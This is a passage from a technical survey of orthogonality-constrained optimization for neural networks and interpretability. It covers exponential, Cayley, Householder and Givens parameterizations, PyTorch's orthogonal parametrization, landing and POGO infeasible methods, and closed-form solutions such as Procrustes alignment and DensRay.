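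If every plane has turned by less than 180°, any two angles add up to less than 360°, so no factor is zero. This agrees with a theorem of Lezcano-Casado, which guarantees a smooth inverse when all eigenvalues of A have imaginary parts smaller than π in magnitude. That region covers almost all rotations. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio report that recurrent networks they initialized inside it stayed there throughout training.

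### The Cayley transform

The Cayley transform replaces the exponential with a linear solve:

R = (I + A)(I − A)⁻¹

It has the same d(d−1)/2 parameters. In the previous section it served as a retraction for one small step, whereas here a single A has to describe the whole rotation. A block of A with entry a turns its plane by θ = 2 arctan(a). Differentiating gives

dθ/da = 2/(1 + a²) = 2cos²(θ/2)

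The factor is 2 at 0°, 1 at 90° and about 0.015 at 170°. For directions that mix planes turned by θ₁ and θ₂, it is 2cos(θ₁/2)cos(θ₂/2). The factor is never zero at a finite A, so the Cayley transform creates no false stationary points. But the transform cannot produce a half turn, which would require an infinite a. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio point out that if the best rotation has −1 as an eigenvalue, the parameters grow without limit.

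Exact half turns are a special case, but near half turns are common in high dimensions because the eigenvalues of a random rotation spread almost evenly around the unit circle. In 4096 dimensions, reaching a target unrelated to the starting basis requires rotating about 114 of the 2048 planes by more than 170°. When two planes are both rotated by 170°, the four directions that mix them all have a Cayley factor of 0.015, less than 1% of its starting value. With the exponential, two of the four have a factor of 0.06 and the other two keep a factor of 1.

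Multiplying the Cayley transform's output R by a diagonal matrix D of ones and minus ones extends the transform's range. Likhosherstov, Davis and colleagues (2020) note in *CWY Parametrization* that matrices of the form RD cover all of O(d), but that finding the right number of minus ones requires a separate search. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio object that fixing D only changes which matrices are unreachable.

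The Cayley transform's limited range matters less when rotating activations into an interpretable basis. Most losses for this task don't depend on the signs of the new coordinates, and flipping the signs of some rows can always bring the best matrix within range. Rotations close to a half turn can still slow the search for that matrix.

### Products of Householder reflections

A Householder reflection flips the direction of one vector v and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged:

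H(v) = I − 2vvᵀ/‖v‖²

Each reflection has determinant −1, so a product of d reflections has determinant (−1)^d. Every d × d orthogonal matrix with that determinant can be written as such a product. For even d, such as 768 or 4096, these products are exactly the rotations.

Using only L < d reflections reduces the number of parameters to dL, but their product then leaves a subspace of at least d − L dimensions unchanged. In a translation model with a 1024-dimensional hidden state, Likhosherstov and colleagues got a test perplexity of 1.41 with 128 reflections and 1.47 with all 1024 (lower is better). Perplexity was worse than either with 256 and 512 reflections, so there was no clear trend. A search for an interpretable basis should use the full set, since otherwise most of the space keeps its original axes.

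Multiplying reflections one after another makes poor use of a GPU. The compact WY (CWY) form computes the same product with a few large matrix multiplications. Put the normalized vectors into the columns of a d×L matrix U, and let S be the L×L upper triangular matrix with ½ on its diagonal and the entries of UᵀU above it. Then

H(v₁)…H(v_L) = I − US⁻¹Uᵀ

For k < d, the first k columns of a product of k reflections form a d×k matrix with orthonormal columns. Likhosherstov and colleagues prove that this truncated form can produce every matrix in St(d,k). It has dk parameters, or 32,768 for eight columns in 4096 dimensions, which is 36 more than the dimension of the Stiefel manifold. Computing the matrix doesn't require forming a d×d matrix, and the only matrix to invert is k×k and triangular.

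The length of v has no effect on H(v), but it does affect training. The gradient with respect to v is perpendicular to v and proportional to 1/‖v‖. A step of a given size also turns a longer vector by a smaller angle, so doubling the length cuts the rotation per step to a quarter. Each plain gradient step is perpendicular to v and can only make it longer, so the effective learning rate declines during training, especially after large gradients. Periodically rescaling v to unit length restores the learning rate without changing the matrix.

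The direction of v causes a less obvious distortion. Take k = 1, so that the learned column is x = H(v)e₁, where e₁ is the first coordinate axis. If v has unit length and β is the angle between x and e₁, the factor is 2 for moving x directly towards or away from e₁, and 2sin(β/2) for each of the other d − 2 directions. The latter factor is zero at x = e₁, so e₁ may be a false stationary point. The convergence theorem of Likhosherstov and colleagues does not rule out stopping there, because it concerns the gradient with respect to v.

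This matters most at the start of training. A random v in 4096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to e₁, so the reflection barely moves e₁ and β is close to zero. The typical factor is then about 0.03 in all but one direction. A better initialization is to draw a random unit vector x and set v to x − e₁, scaled to unit length. β is then about 90° and the factor is about 1.4.

### Products of Givens rotations

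A Givens rotation G(i, j, η) turns the plane of coordinates i and j by the angle η. It equals the identity except for cos η at positions (i, i) and (j, j) and ±sin η at (i, j) and (j, i). *Efficient coordinate-descent for orthogonal matrices through Givens rotations* (Shalit and Chechik, 2013) notes that any matrix in SO(d) is a product of at most d(d−1)/2 Givens rotations, and that applying one to a dense d×d matrix takes 6d operations.

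When the order of the coordinate pairs is fixed, the angles are the parameters, and the distortion takes the form of gimbal lock. In three dimensions, for example, the rotation is R = G(1, 2, a)G(1, 3, b)G(2, 3, c). When b = 90°, the middle rotation lines up the axes of the other two, so changing a and changing c have the same effect up to sign, and one direction of movement is lost. The smallest factor by which a small change in the angles is scaled is √(1 − |sin b|), which is 1 at b = 0, 0.37 at 60° and zero at 90°. A 4096-dimensional rotation needs more than eight million angles, and the same loss can occur among any three coordinates whose rotations follow one another in this way.

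Shalit and Chechik avoid the problem by never storing a long product of rotations. Their algorithm picks a random pair of coordinates, finds the rotation angle for that pair that minimizes the loss, multiplies the current matrix by that rotation and repeats. Each rotation starts from an angle of zero, where there is no distortion. On gene-expression data with 12,600 genes and 102 samples, the algorithm found sparser principal components than a standard method did, and they explained more variance and took less computation. Like random submanifold descent, the algorithm suits losses on stored data better than losses that require running a language model.

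| Parameterization | Matrices reached | Parameters | Where the gradient fades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | All rotations | d(d−1)/2 | Two planes whose angles add up to nearly 360° |
| Cayley | Rotations without a half turn | d(d−1)/2 | Any plane close to a half turn |
| d Householder reflections | Determinant (−1)^d | d² | Long vectors, some arrangements of vectors |
| First k columns of k reflections | All of St(d,k), k < d | dk | Long vectors; for k = 1, a column close to e₁ |
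| Givens rotations | All rotations | d(d−1)/2 | Gimbal lock |

### Moving the base point

The exponential and the Cayley transform distort least near A = 0. Lezcano-Casado therefore proposed keeping A small by moving the point from which it measures the rotation. The method, called dynamic trivialization, writes R = B exp(A), where B is a fixed orthogonal matrix called the base. It then repeats two steps:

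1. Train A for K steps with any optimizer, starting from A = 0.
2. Replace B with B exp(A) and set A back to zero.

The second step leaves R unchanged but resets all the factors to 1. The Cayley transform or another retraction can replace the exponential. The Cayley transform can then reach even a half turn, as two quarter turns from successive bases.

Riemannian gradient descent is the case K = 1 with plain gradient steps. At A = 0, the gradient with respect to A is the Riemannian gradient, so the new matrix is B exp(−η × gradient), which is one Riemannian step with the exponential as its retraction. K = ∞ gives an ordinary parameterization with a fixed base. With intermediate values, Adam can accumulate momentum and step sizes in one fixed vector space for K steps, and the base changes before the distortion builds up.

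Lezcano-Casado compared three settings by training recurrent networks with an orthogonal weight matrix to predict the next frame of recorded speech. With 425 hidden units, the mean squared error on test data was 4.17 for K = 1, 1.99 for K = 100 and 1.97 for a base that stayed at the starting matrix. An earlier version of the exponential method, which fixed the base at the identity, had an error of 5.48.

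Most of the improvement came from placing the base at the starting matrix. Moving it during training brought no further gain, and moving it at every step made results worse, possibly because the optimizer's running averages refer to coordinates that change each time the base moves. These were small recurrent networks, where the trained matrix may stay close to its initial value. An interpretability method that starts from a random basis may end much further from its starting point, so a moving base could matter more there.

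### What PyTorch does

PyTorch implements these methods in a single function, *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.orthogonal*. According to its documentation, the function defaults to the exponential if the matrix is square or complex and to Householder reflections otherwise. A full d×d rotation and a d×k basis for a subspace therefore get different parameterizations unless the user chooses one. The documentation adds that the exponential and Cayley options often converge faster than Householder, but take longer to compute for very thin or very wide matrices. For a thin matrix, these two options compute the exponential or Cayley transform of a full d×d skew-symmetric matrix and keep k columns.

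The documentation also states that the default setting implements the "Dynamic Trivialization Framework", but the base does not move during training. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.parametrizations*, the forward pass only multiplies by the stored base. Only `right_inverse` sets the base, and it runs when the user first applies the parameterization or later assigns a new value to the weight. The default is therefore K = ∞, with the base at the starting matrix. GeoTorch has the same design.

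Users who want a moving base have to move it themselves by assigning the current weight back to itself every few hundred steps. For a thin matrix, this also draws new random columns to complete the base to a full d×d matrix. The optimizer's stored momentum then refers to directions defined by the old base, so users should clear it at the same time. The base also takes up much more memory than the learned matrix. For eight columns in 4096 dimensions, the base has 16.8 million entries, while the learned matrix has about 33,000.

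PyTorch's version of the Householder method avoids the poor initialization described above. It fixes the leading entry of each vector at 1 and learns only the entries below it, which leaves as many free parameters as the Stiefel manifold has dimensions. For the first column, the factor is then 2cos²(β/2) in every direction, where β is now the angle between the column and its starting position. This is the same formula as for a single plane under the Cayley transform, with the same limitation that the column can approach the exact opposite of its starting position but never reach it. In high dimensions, a learned direction unrelated to its starting position ends up about 90° away, where the factor has only halved.

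The Cayley option in both PyTorch and GeoTorch uses A/2 in place of A, which halves the factor to cos²(θ/2). Under plain gradient descent, a learning rate tuned for the formula without the ½ will therefore be too small for these libraries.

Weight decay has no effect under Riemannian descent, but it does with any of these options because it acts on θ. With the exponential or Cayley option, it shrinks A and so pulls the rotation back towards the base. With the Householder option, it can set columns to zero, so the matrix is no longer orthogonal. PyTorch stores a sign for each column, initially −1, on the diagonal of the trainable parameter, and the forward pass truncates that number to an integer before multiplying the column by it. One step of weight decay changes −1 to about −0.99999, which truncates to 0. With the code as written, weight decay must therefore be off for this parameter.

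### Truncated Cayley series

For large matrices, the linear solve in the Cayley transform takes a lot of computation. Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation*, replace the inverse with the first terms of its power series:

R ≈ (I + A)(I + A + A² + … + Aᵐ)

POET pretrains language models by keeping each random initial weight matrix W₀ fixed and learning rotations R and P on either side of it, so that the weights become RW₀P. OFTv2, a fine-tuning method, uses the same series.

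The series converges only if all eigenvalues of A have magnitude below 1. An eigenvalue pair ±ia rotates its plane by 2 arctan(a), so every rotation must be smaller than 90°. Truncating the series gives R(I − Aᵐ⁺¹), where R is the exact Cayley matrix, so the result is no longer exactly orthogonal. With m = 5, each plane is stretched by a factor of 1 + a⁶. The error is 0.02% for a rotation of 28° and 1.6% for 53°, but lengths double at 90°.

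POET keeps the rotations small by regularly merging them into the weights and resetting A to zero, which in effect moves the base. It also trains only part of each rotation at a time, and picks a new random part at each reset. Qiu and colleagues measured how validation perplexity varied with the number of series terms and the number of steps between resets. In a model with 130 million parameters, training failed with one term beyond the identity, and perplexity was 22.56 with two terms, 20.22 with four and 20.19 with five. In a model with 60 million parameters, perplexity was 30.29 with resets every 5 steps, 25.31 with resets every 400 and 25.58 with resets every 1600.

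Frequent resets therefore hurt POET, as they did Lezcano-Casado's recurrent networks, although in POET a short interval also gives each random part less training before the next one replaces it. A few hundred steps between resets is a reasonable first choice for an interpretability problem that needs a moving base.

Small errors in orthogonality matter more for interpretability than for pretraining. A method that rotates a hidden state with a learned matrix R, edits some coordinates and rotates back usually uses the transpose of R as its inverse. If R is only approximately orthogonal, this changes the hidden state even when the edit does nothing, and the change could be mistaken for an effect of the intervention. Running the model with an empty edit tests for this, because the output should stay the same. A final QR or polar step makes R orthogonal up to rounding error before anyone interprets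 it.

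## Methods that leave the constraint set: penalties, landing and approximate projection

Infeasible methods let X leave the constraint set during training and push it back with corrections that need only matrix multiplications. They avoid the factorizations and inverses that retractions require and the distortion that parameterizations introduce. But XᵀX differs from I at almost every step, so users need to know how large the difference is and whether it affects their result.

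### The quadratic penalty

The simplest infeasible method adds a penalty to the loss f and runs an ordinary optimizer on the sum:

min over X of f(X) + λ‖XᵀX − I‖²

The minimum of this sum generally does not satisfy the constraint. Write E = XᵀX − I for the violation and G for the gradient of f. The gradient of the sum is G + 4λXE. Setting it to zero and multiplying by Xᵀ gives XᵀG = −4λXᵀXE, and since XᵀX is close to I,

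E ≈ −sym(XᵀG)/(4λ)

A matrix with violation E lies about ½XE away from the nearest orthonormal one, so the minimum of the penalized loss lies off the constraint set by about X·sym(XᵀG)/(8λ). Riemannian descent projects away the sym(XᵀG) part of the gradient, which measures how much the loss could fall if the columns could change their lengths and the angles between them.

In the earlier example of minimizing −½xᵀAx with A = diag(3, 1), the penalized minimum is at x = (r, 0) with r² = 1 + 3/(4λ). The length of x is 1.323 for λ = 1, 1.037 for λ = 10 and 1.004 for λ = 100.

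Raising λ reduces this bias but makes the problem stiff, meaning that the loss curves much more sharply across the constraint set than along it. In the example, the curvature at the minimum is 2 along the circle and 8λ + 6 across it. Gradient descent diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, so λ = 100 caps the learning rate at about 0.0025 and makes progress along the circle slow. Riemannian descent avoids this cap because it stays on the circle, where the curvature is 2. Getting the length right to 0.1% with a penalty requires λ ≈ 375, which raises the ratio of the two curvatures to about 1,500.

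The bias can distort an interpretability result. In subspace finding, the edit adds XXᵀ(h_s − h_b) to the hidden state, so a direction of length 1.037 swaps in 107.5% of the difference between the two inputs along that direction. Using the exact projector X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ instead makes the loss the same for every basis of the subspace, orthonormal or not, so XᵀG = 0 and the bias disappears. This requires inverting a k×k matrix. For probes and steering vectors, dividing each column by its length removes the bias in the lengths but not in the angles.

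Su and Huang (2026), in *An Inexact Riemannian Gradient Descent Algorithm on the Stiefel Manifold*, also review exact penalties, which are more elaborate functions whose stationary points near the constraint set are also stationary points of the constrained problem, without λ going to infinity. They still have a coefficient to tune, since too small a value makes the violation shrink slowly and too large a value worsens convergence near the solution.

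### The landing field

Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Fast and accurate optimization on the orthogonal manifold without retraction*, removed the bias by changing the direction of the step instead of the loss. They treated square matrices, and Ablin, Vary and Gao (2023), in *Infeasible Deterministic, Stochastic, and Variance-Reduction Algorithms for Optimization under Orthogonality Constraints*, extended the method to d×k matrices. Each landing step is

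X ← X − η(ψX + ωXE), where ψ = ½(GXᵀ − XGᵀ)

The term ωXE pulls X towards the constraint set. It is the gradient of a quadratic penalty, with ω in place of 4λ. The term ψX reduces the loss, and on the constraint set it equals half the canonical gradient. Computing ψX as ½(G(XᵀX) − X(GᵀX)) avoids forming the d×d matrix ψ.

The loss term does not counteract the pull, because ψ is skew-symmetric (ψᵀ = −ψ). Moving X by tψX for small t changes XᵀX by tXᵀ(ψ + ψᵀ)X to first order, which is zero. This holds at any X, including one far from orthonormal. Goyens, Absil and Feppon (2025), in *Geometric design of the tangent term in landing algorithms for orthogonality constraints*, describe the space of matrices as a set of layers, each containing all the matrices with the same value of XᵀX. The term ψX moves X within its layer, and the pull moves it towards the layer where XᵀX = I.

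The two terms are also perpendicular, because their inner product is −ω·tr(XᵀψX·E), and the product of the skew-symmetric matrix XᵀψX and the symmetric matrix E has trace zero. The squared length of the step direction is therefore ‖ψX‖² + ω²‖XE‖², which is zero only if both terms are zero. If X has full rank, XE = 0 forces E = 0, and ψX = 0 then means that the Riemannian gradient is zero. The landing method can thus stop only at stationary points of the original constrained problem, whatever the value of ω.

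The penalty method lacks this property because it uses all of G, including the part that lengthens the columns, and that part can cancel the pull. At (1.323, 0), where the penalty method with λ = 1 converges, G is parallel to x, so Gxᵀ is symmetric and ψ = 0. The landing step there consists only of the pull, which shrinks x towards length one.

For square matrices, Ablin and Peyré count three matrix multiplications for the landing field and two for the gradient of the penalty. The landing field is not the gradient of any function, so no single quantity is guaranteed to decrease during training. It therefore helps to track the loss and ‖E‖ separately.

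### Step sizes and the violation that remains

If landing steps were infinitely small, a matrix that started on the constraint set would never leave it. A finite step does leave, because the set is curved. The loss term alone changes XᵀX by exactly η²(ψX)ᵀ(ψX), which can lengthen columns but never shorten them. Meanwhile the pull multiplies E by roughly 1 − 2ηω at each step. These effects balance when

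‖E‖ ≈ ηa²/(2ω)

where a is the typical size of ψ. Ablin and Peyré call their derivation informal but report that the estimate is close to what they observed. With η = 0.01 and a = ω = 1, it gives a violation of 0.005.

The orthogonality violation goes to zero as the gradient does. Minibatch gradients never settle at zero, though, so training with a fixed learning rate leaves a permanent violation. A decaying learning rate or a final QR step removes it.

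A large step can move X so far from the constraint set that the pull back toward it overshoots. It can also make X lose rank, and then the argument that rules out false stopping points no longer applies. The user therefore sets a bound ε on the violation, usually 0.5. Any ε below 1 keeps X at full rank, because a matrix without full rank has ‖E‖ ≥ 1. At each step the algorithm computes a learning rate η* that is guaranteed to keep the next violation within ε, and uses the smaller of η and η*. Given ε, η* depends only on ‖ψ‖ and the current violation, and it equals √ε/‖ψ‖ when X is orthonormal.

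A bound of 0.5 is loose for interpretability, since it allows column norms from 0.71 to 1.22. Javaloy and Vergari (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Way to Optimize Orthogonal Matrices at Scale*, object that nobody can predict when the matrix will land, which makes it hard to stop training early. In one of their experiments with landing, the matrix reached the bound soon after the start and moved slowly back toward orthogonality for the rest of training.

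The violation stays much smaller when the strength of the pull is separate from the learning rate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction-Free Optimization over the Stiefel Manifold for the LoRA Fine-Tuning*, subtract ⅓XE at every step, however small η becomes. By the same balancing argument, the violation then settles at about 1.5η²a², or 0.00015 in the example above. The fixed coefficient also leaves one less parameter to tune. *Infeasible Momentum Orthogonalized Methods for Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold* (2026) combines landing with the polar-factor steps of Muon, and also obtains a tighter bound on the violation when the pull has a fixed step size.

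### POGO: correcting each step immediately

A landing step computes its pull at the old X, so it corrects the error of earlier steps while adding a new one. Javaloy and Vergari's method, POGO, takes the tangent step first and computes the correction at the point it reaches:

1. M = X − ηψX
2. X ← M + ½M(I − MᵀM)

They store directions as rows instead of columns, so in their notation the second line is M + ½(I − MMᵀ)M. By their count, a step takes five matrix products. It needs neither ω nor a safeguard.

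The factor ½ comes from the polar retraction, which would return M(MᵀM)^(−1/2). For a number z close to 1, the first-order Taylor approximation of z^(−1/2) is 1 − ½(z − 1), or 3/2 − z/2. Putting MᵀM in place of z gives

M(3/2·I − ½MᵀM) = M + ½M(I − MᵀM)

This changes each singular value σ of M to σ(3 − σ²)/2 and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. If σ = 1 + e, the new value is about 1 − 1.5e², so the correction roughly squares the error. The tangent step makes an error proportional to η², so the error after the correction is proportional to η⁴.

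The approximation has a noticeable error when the step is large. The tangent step in the earlier example gave M = (0.984, 0.512), whose length is 1.109. POGO's correction multiplies M by 0.885 and returns (0.871, 0.453), which points in exactly the right direction but has length 0.981. Using this vector as x in h − xxᵀh to erase the direction would leave 3.7% of the component along it. With a tangent step one tenth as long, the error in length would be only two parts in a million.

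Javaloy and Vergari's guarantee requires ξ = η‖G‖ to stay below 1. After one step from an orthonormal X, the violation is then at most (¾ + ¼ξ²)ξ⁴, which is 0.05 for ξ = 0.5 and 0.00008 for ξ = 0.1. They also prove that the errors do not build up over many steps. The step in the example is too large for this guarantee. For a single direction, ψx is half the Euclidean tangent gradient, so reaching M takes a learning rate of 1, and ξ is 1.97. If a tangent step is longer than √2, some singular value of M exceeds √3, and the correction reverses the sign of that part of the matrix. Clipping or normalizing the gradient prevents this.

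POGO also makes momentum and adaptive learning rates easy to add. The matrix ψ is skew-symmetric whatever matrix replaces G, so an ordinary optimizer can process the gradient first, and the tangent step can use its output. For a thin X, this takes much less memory than Ablin and Peyré's momentum rule, which keeps a running average of the d×d matrix ψ. Javaloy and Vergari recommend optimizers whose output is a linear function of the gradient up to an overall scale. That excludes Adam, because it rescales each entry separately.

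### The same correction under other names

POGO's correction is one Newton–Schulz iteration. Repeatedly applying Z ← ½Z(3I − ZᵀZ) converges to the polar factor of the initial Z whenever ‖ZᵀZ − I‖ starts below 1. In the example, a second iteration would bring the length from 0.981 to 0.9995 and require two more matrix products. Adding it is sensible for anyone who needs large steps or wants columns that stay nearly orthonormal throughout training.

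Su and Huang arrived at the same update from Riemannian gradient descent. They take the tangent step along −ψX and replace the retraction with a single Newton–Schulz iteration. With a fixed learning rate, their method is the same as the basic form of POGO. They contribute a rule for choosing the step size. The algorithm tries a step and shortens it if the loss has not fallen enough, allowing a small slack for the constraint violation. They prove that one Newton–Schulz iteration per step is enough for convergence. Like random submanifold descent, their method is best suited to losses on stored activations. For random batches, they give a version with declining step sizes.

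SLPG, an earlier method by Liu, Xiao and Yuan, also ends each step with this correction, as Javaloy and Vergari point out. For a smooth loss, its tangent step uses the Euclidean gradient formula, G − X·sym(XᵀG), instead of ψX. The choice between these two matters mainly for probes and steering vectors with several columns, as does the choice between the Euclidean and canonical gradients. Liu and colleagues designed SLPG for losses with a non-smooth term, so it is a natural candidate for learning directions with many entries equal to zero.

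### Random sketches and other constraints

Matrix products can take too long when X is a full rotation. In *The sketched landing method for large-scale optimization under orthogonality constraints*, Goyens, Mataigne and Absil (2026) shrink them with random d×r matrices S, called sketches, for which SSᵀ equals the identity on average. The simplest sketch picks r coordinates at random and rescales them. Once G is available, a step takes on the order of kr² operations instead of dk². For a 4096-dimensional rotation with r = 64, that is about 4,000 times fewer. But the step is much noisier, and the convergence proof requires declining step sizes and assumes that X stays close to the constraint set. Sketching also requires r to be well below k, so it doesn't help when X has only eight columns.

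In *The Riemannian Landing Method*, Goyens and Feppon (2026) extend landing to any smooth equality constraint c(x) = 0 and any choice of inner product. They trace the idea to gradient projection methods of the 1970s and show that particular inner products turn landing into sequential quadratic programming, a standard method that repeatedly solves a quadratic approximation of the problem with linearized constraints. They use this connection to derive a step-size rule that doesn't require knowing in advance how fast the gradients can change. *A second-order method landing on the Stiefel manifold via Newton–Schulz iteration* (2026) adds curvature information to the landing step without using retractions.

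### Whether small violations matter

The most direct evidence comes from orthogonal fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained weight matrix W by multiplying it by a learned rotation. *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rotation with its first-order approximation I + S, where S is skew-symmetric, so the adapted weight is W(I + S). Because (I + S)ᵀ(I + S) = I − S², the violation of orthogonality is exactly ‖S‖² in the spectral norm. The method restores orthogonality by multiplying W by the polar factor of I + S and resetting S to zero.

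The experiments compared training without restoration and training with restoration once per epoch (one pass through the data) in seven settings. The baseline was each setting's existing orthogonal fine-tuning method.

| Setting and measure | Reference | No restoration | Restoration each epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language understanding, block-diagonal S (score) | 88.81 | 87.77 | 89.45 |
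| Language understanding, S within a fixed subspace (score) | 88.01 | 87.03 | 88.19 |
| Language understanding, butterfly-structured S (score) | 87.76 | 87.07 | 88.31 |
| Commonsense reasoning (score) | 86.82 | 86.84 | 87.23 |
| Change in general capability after fine-tuning | −2.60 | −13.35 | −2.53 |
| Images from segmentation maps (overlap score) | 27.18 | 26.32 | 29.45 |
| Faces from landmarks (error, lower is better) | 7.03 | 6.86 | 5.36 |

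Restoration helped in all seven. It helped most on general capability, where the model without restoration lost 10.82 points more. Projecting that model's transforms onto the orthogonal group after training recovered only 0.24 of those points. The damage therefore happened during training, when the optimizer adjusted the model around transforms that were not rotations.

Zhao and colleagues found that penalizing the size of S worked less well than restoration. With the penalty, either the violation stayed above their target or the score on one language task fell by as much as 13.9 points.

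Violations much smaller than these unchecked ones seem harmless. Zhao and colleagues' main method restores orthogonality whenever ‖S‖ reaches 0.10, which keeps the violation at or below 0.01. Restoring it after every step gave no measurable gain. Raising the threshold to 0.20, which allows a violation of 0.04, did not lower any language-understanding score by more than one standard error. Restoration also did not help on average when a longer truncated Cayley series replaced I + S and the approximation was already accurate. It lowered the average score by 0.22 points, because a loss of 3.03 points on one task outweighed gains on the other five.

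Violation may be only part of the explanation. Each restoration also resets S to zero, which moves the base point of the parameterization and changes how the optimizer's running averages apply. In a variant that builds S from two low-rank factors, restoration lowered the average score by 0.35 points. Zhao and colleagues note that the reset in this variant sets one factor to zero, which makes the gradient of the other factor zero.

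*ProLand* (2026) reports a smaller comparison using LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix. Compared with training that used neither method, retraction cut the median orthogonality violation about 200-fold and landing cut it about 13-fold. Landing still had the highest mean accuracy. Accuracy was 39.67 with retraction and 38.93 with neither method, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. The experiment therefore gives little reason to enforce exact orthogonality at every step.

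Both studies constrain weights rather than activations. In fine-tuning, the only test is whether the model performs well, and later training can compensate for a slightly stretched weight matrix. As with truncated Cayley series, violations matter more in interpretability because they can change the reported effect of an edit without hurting the loss. A violation of 0.01 can change the size of a swapped component by up to 1%, which is probably negligible next to sampling error, but a violation of 0.5 would not be negligible.

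A reasonable procedure is to keep the violation below about 0.01 throughout training, finish with a QR or polar step, then remeasure the loss and intervention effects with the corrected matrix. If either changes noticeably, the earlier results depended on the violation, and the run needs a smaller learning rate or a retraction. The final step should use at least single precision. Zhao and colleagues found that, with a restoration threshold of 0.05, restoring in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, left a violation 20 times larger than their bound.

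## Problems with a direct solution by eigendecomposition, SVD or convex relaxation

A standard matrix factorization gives the global optimum of some orthogonality-constrained problems, so they need no learning rate, retraction or penalty. A small change to the loss gives a closed-form solution to some others that appear to need an iterative method.

### Maximizing a trace

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the k-dimensional subspace that keeps as much as possible of the variance in a set of activations. Suppose the activations have mean zero and covariance matrix C. Replacing h with its projection XXᵀh causes a squared error of ‖h‖² − ‖Xᵀh‖², so minimizing the average error amounts to

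max over X ∈ St(d,k) of tr(XᵀCX)

The same argument solves this problem for any symmetric matrix A in place of C. Write A = VΛVᵀ with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, and set Y = VᵀX, which also has orthonormal columns. Then

tr(XᵀAX) = tr(YᵀΛY) = Σᵢ λᵢwᵢ

where wᵢ is the squared length of the i-th row of Y. Each wᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to k. The sum is largest when the k largest eigenvalues each get a weight of 1, so the top k eigenvectors span an optimal subspace.

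### Aligning two sets of activations

The orthogonal Procrustes problem asks for the orthogonal matrix that best maps one set of vectors onto another. Let the columns of S and T be matching activations, for example from two models reading the same text:

min over R ∈ O(d) of ‖RS − T‖²

Because R preserves the length of every column of S, ‖RS − T‖² = ‖S‖² + ‖T‖² − 2tr(RᵀM), where M = TSᵀ. Only the last term depends on R. With the SVD M = UΣVᵀ, tr(RᵀM) = Σᵢ σᵢzᵢᵢ, where Z = VᵀRᵀU. Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the sum is largest when Z = I. The solution is therefore R = UVᵀ, the polar factor of M. If R must be a rotation and UVᵀ has determinant −1, negating the column of U that corresponds to the smallest singular value gives the best rotation.

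Take s₁ = (2, 0) and s₂ = (0, 2), with targets t₁ = (−1, 2) and t₂ = (−2, 1). The squared distances to the targets add up to 18 before alignment. The matrix M = t₁s₁ᵀ + t₂s₂ᵀ has rows (−2, −4) and (4, 2), and its SVD is

- σ₁ = 6, u₁ = (−1, 1)/√2, v₁ = (1, 1)/√2
- σ₂ = 2, u₂ = (1, 1)/√2, v₂ = (1, −1)/√2

Adding u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ gives a matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter turn. It sends s₁ to (0, 2) and s₂ to (−2, 0), each at distance 1 from its target, so the error falls to 2. The formula also gives 8 + 10 − 2(6 + 2) = 2. An unconstrained linear map could fit both points exactly, but it would have to stretch one direction by a factor of 1.5 and halve the other.

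R is unique only if the data span the space. With 1,000 pairs of activations in 4,096 dimensions, M has rank at most 1,000, and R is arbitrary on the remaining 3,096 or more dimensions.

Recent work uses Procrustes maps to transfer directions from one language model to another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) transferred probes between models and scored them relative to the receiving model's own probe, which scores 1. In 10 of 12 cases, the Procrustes map did about as well as a transfer rule designed for probes, scoring 0.80–0.95 against 0.81–0.91. It did worse in the other two, both transfers of sentiment probes into Gemma, scoring 0.57 and 0.76 against 0.86 and 0.91. For steering vectors, *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that Procrustes was the best of its translation methods at every layer, though it scored 5.6 points lower on a measure of faithfulness than vectors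 computed in the target model. Procrustes maps can also connect models of different widths. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rectangular Procrustes map on one set of shared concepts and steers with it on others.

### Densifier and DensRay

Word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, provided an early direct comparison between gradient descent and a closed form. Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, introduced Densifier, which rotates the embedding space so that a few coordinates carry one property, such as sentiment. It starts from a lexicon that labels words as positive or negative. In the one-dimensional case, it looks for a unit vector q that separates words with different labels and brings together words with the same label:

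max over q of α Σ |qᵀd| over different-label pairs − (1 − α) Σ |qᵀd| over same-label pairs

where d is the difference between the two words' embeddings.

Densifier learns a full orthogonal matrix Q that has q as one of its rows. After each stochastic gradient step, it replaces Q with its polar factor. Rothe and colleagues found training sensitive to the learning rate. When the rate was too large, Q jumped to an effectively random new matrix. They started with a rate of 5 and multiplied it by 0.99 at each iteration. The loss typically stayed flat at first, fell steeply over about 50 iterations and then levelled off. Training took less than five minutes.

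They then used each word's position along q to predict its sentiment, and scored the predictions with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On a public benchmark of Twitter words and phrases, Densifier scored 0.654, compared with 0.626 for the competition's winner. It scored 0.623 when predicting how concrete English words are, but only 0.361 when predicting how frequent they are. For English sentiment, one dimension did about as well as larger subspaces.

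Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, squared the distances in the objective. Since (qᵀd)² = qᵀddᵀq, the whole objective becomes qᵀAq, with

A = α₁ Σ ddᵀ over different-label pairs − α₂ Σ ddᵀ over same-label pairs

The solution is the top eigenvector of A. They called this method DensRay and compared it with Densifier and a linear support vector machine (SVM) classifier, after removing duplicates and overlap between training and test words.

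| Task | Densifier | DensRay | Linear SVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, Czech | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.585 |
| Sentiment, German | 0.636 | 0.631 | 0.677 |
| Sentiment, Spanish | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.576 |
| Sentiment, French | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.565 |
| Sentiment, English news | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.625 |
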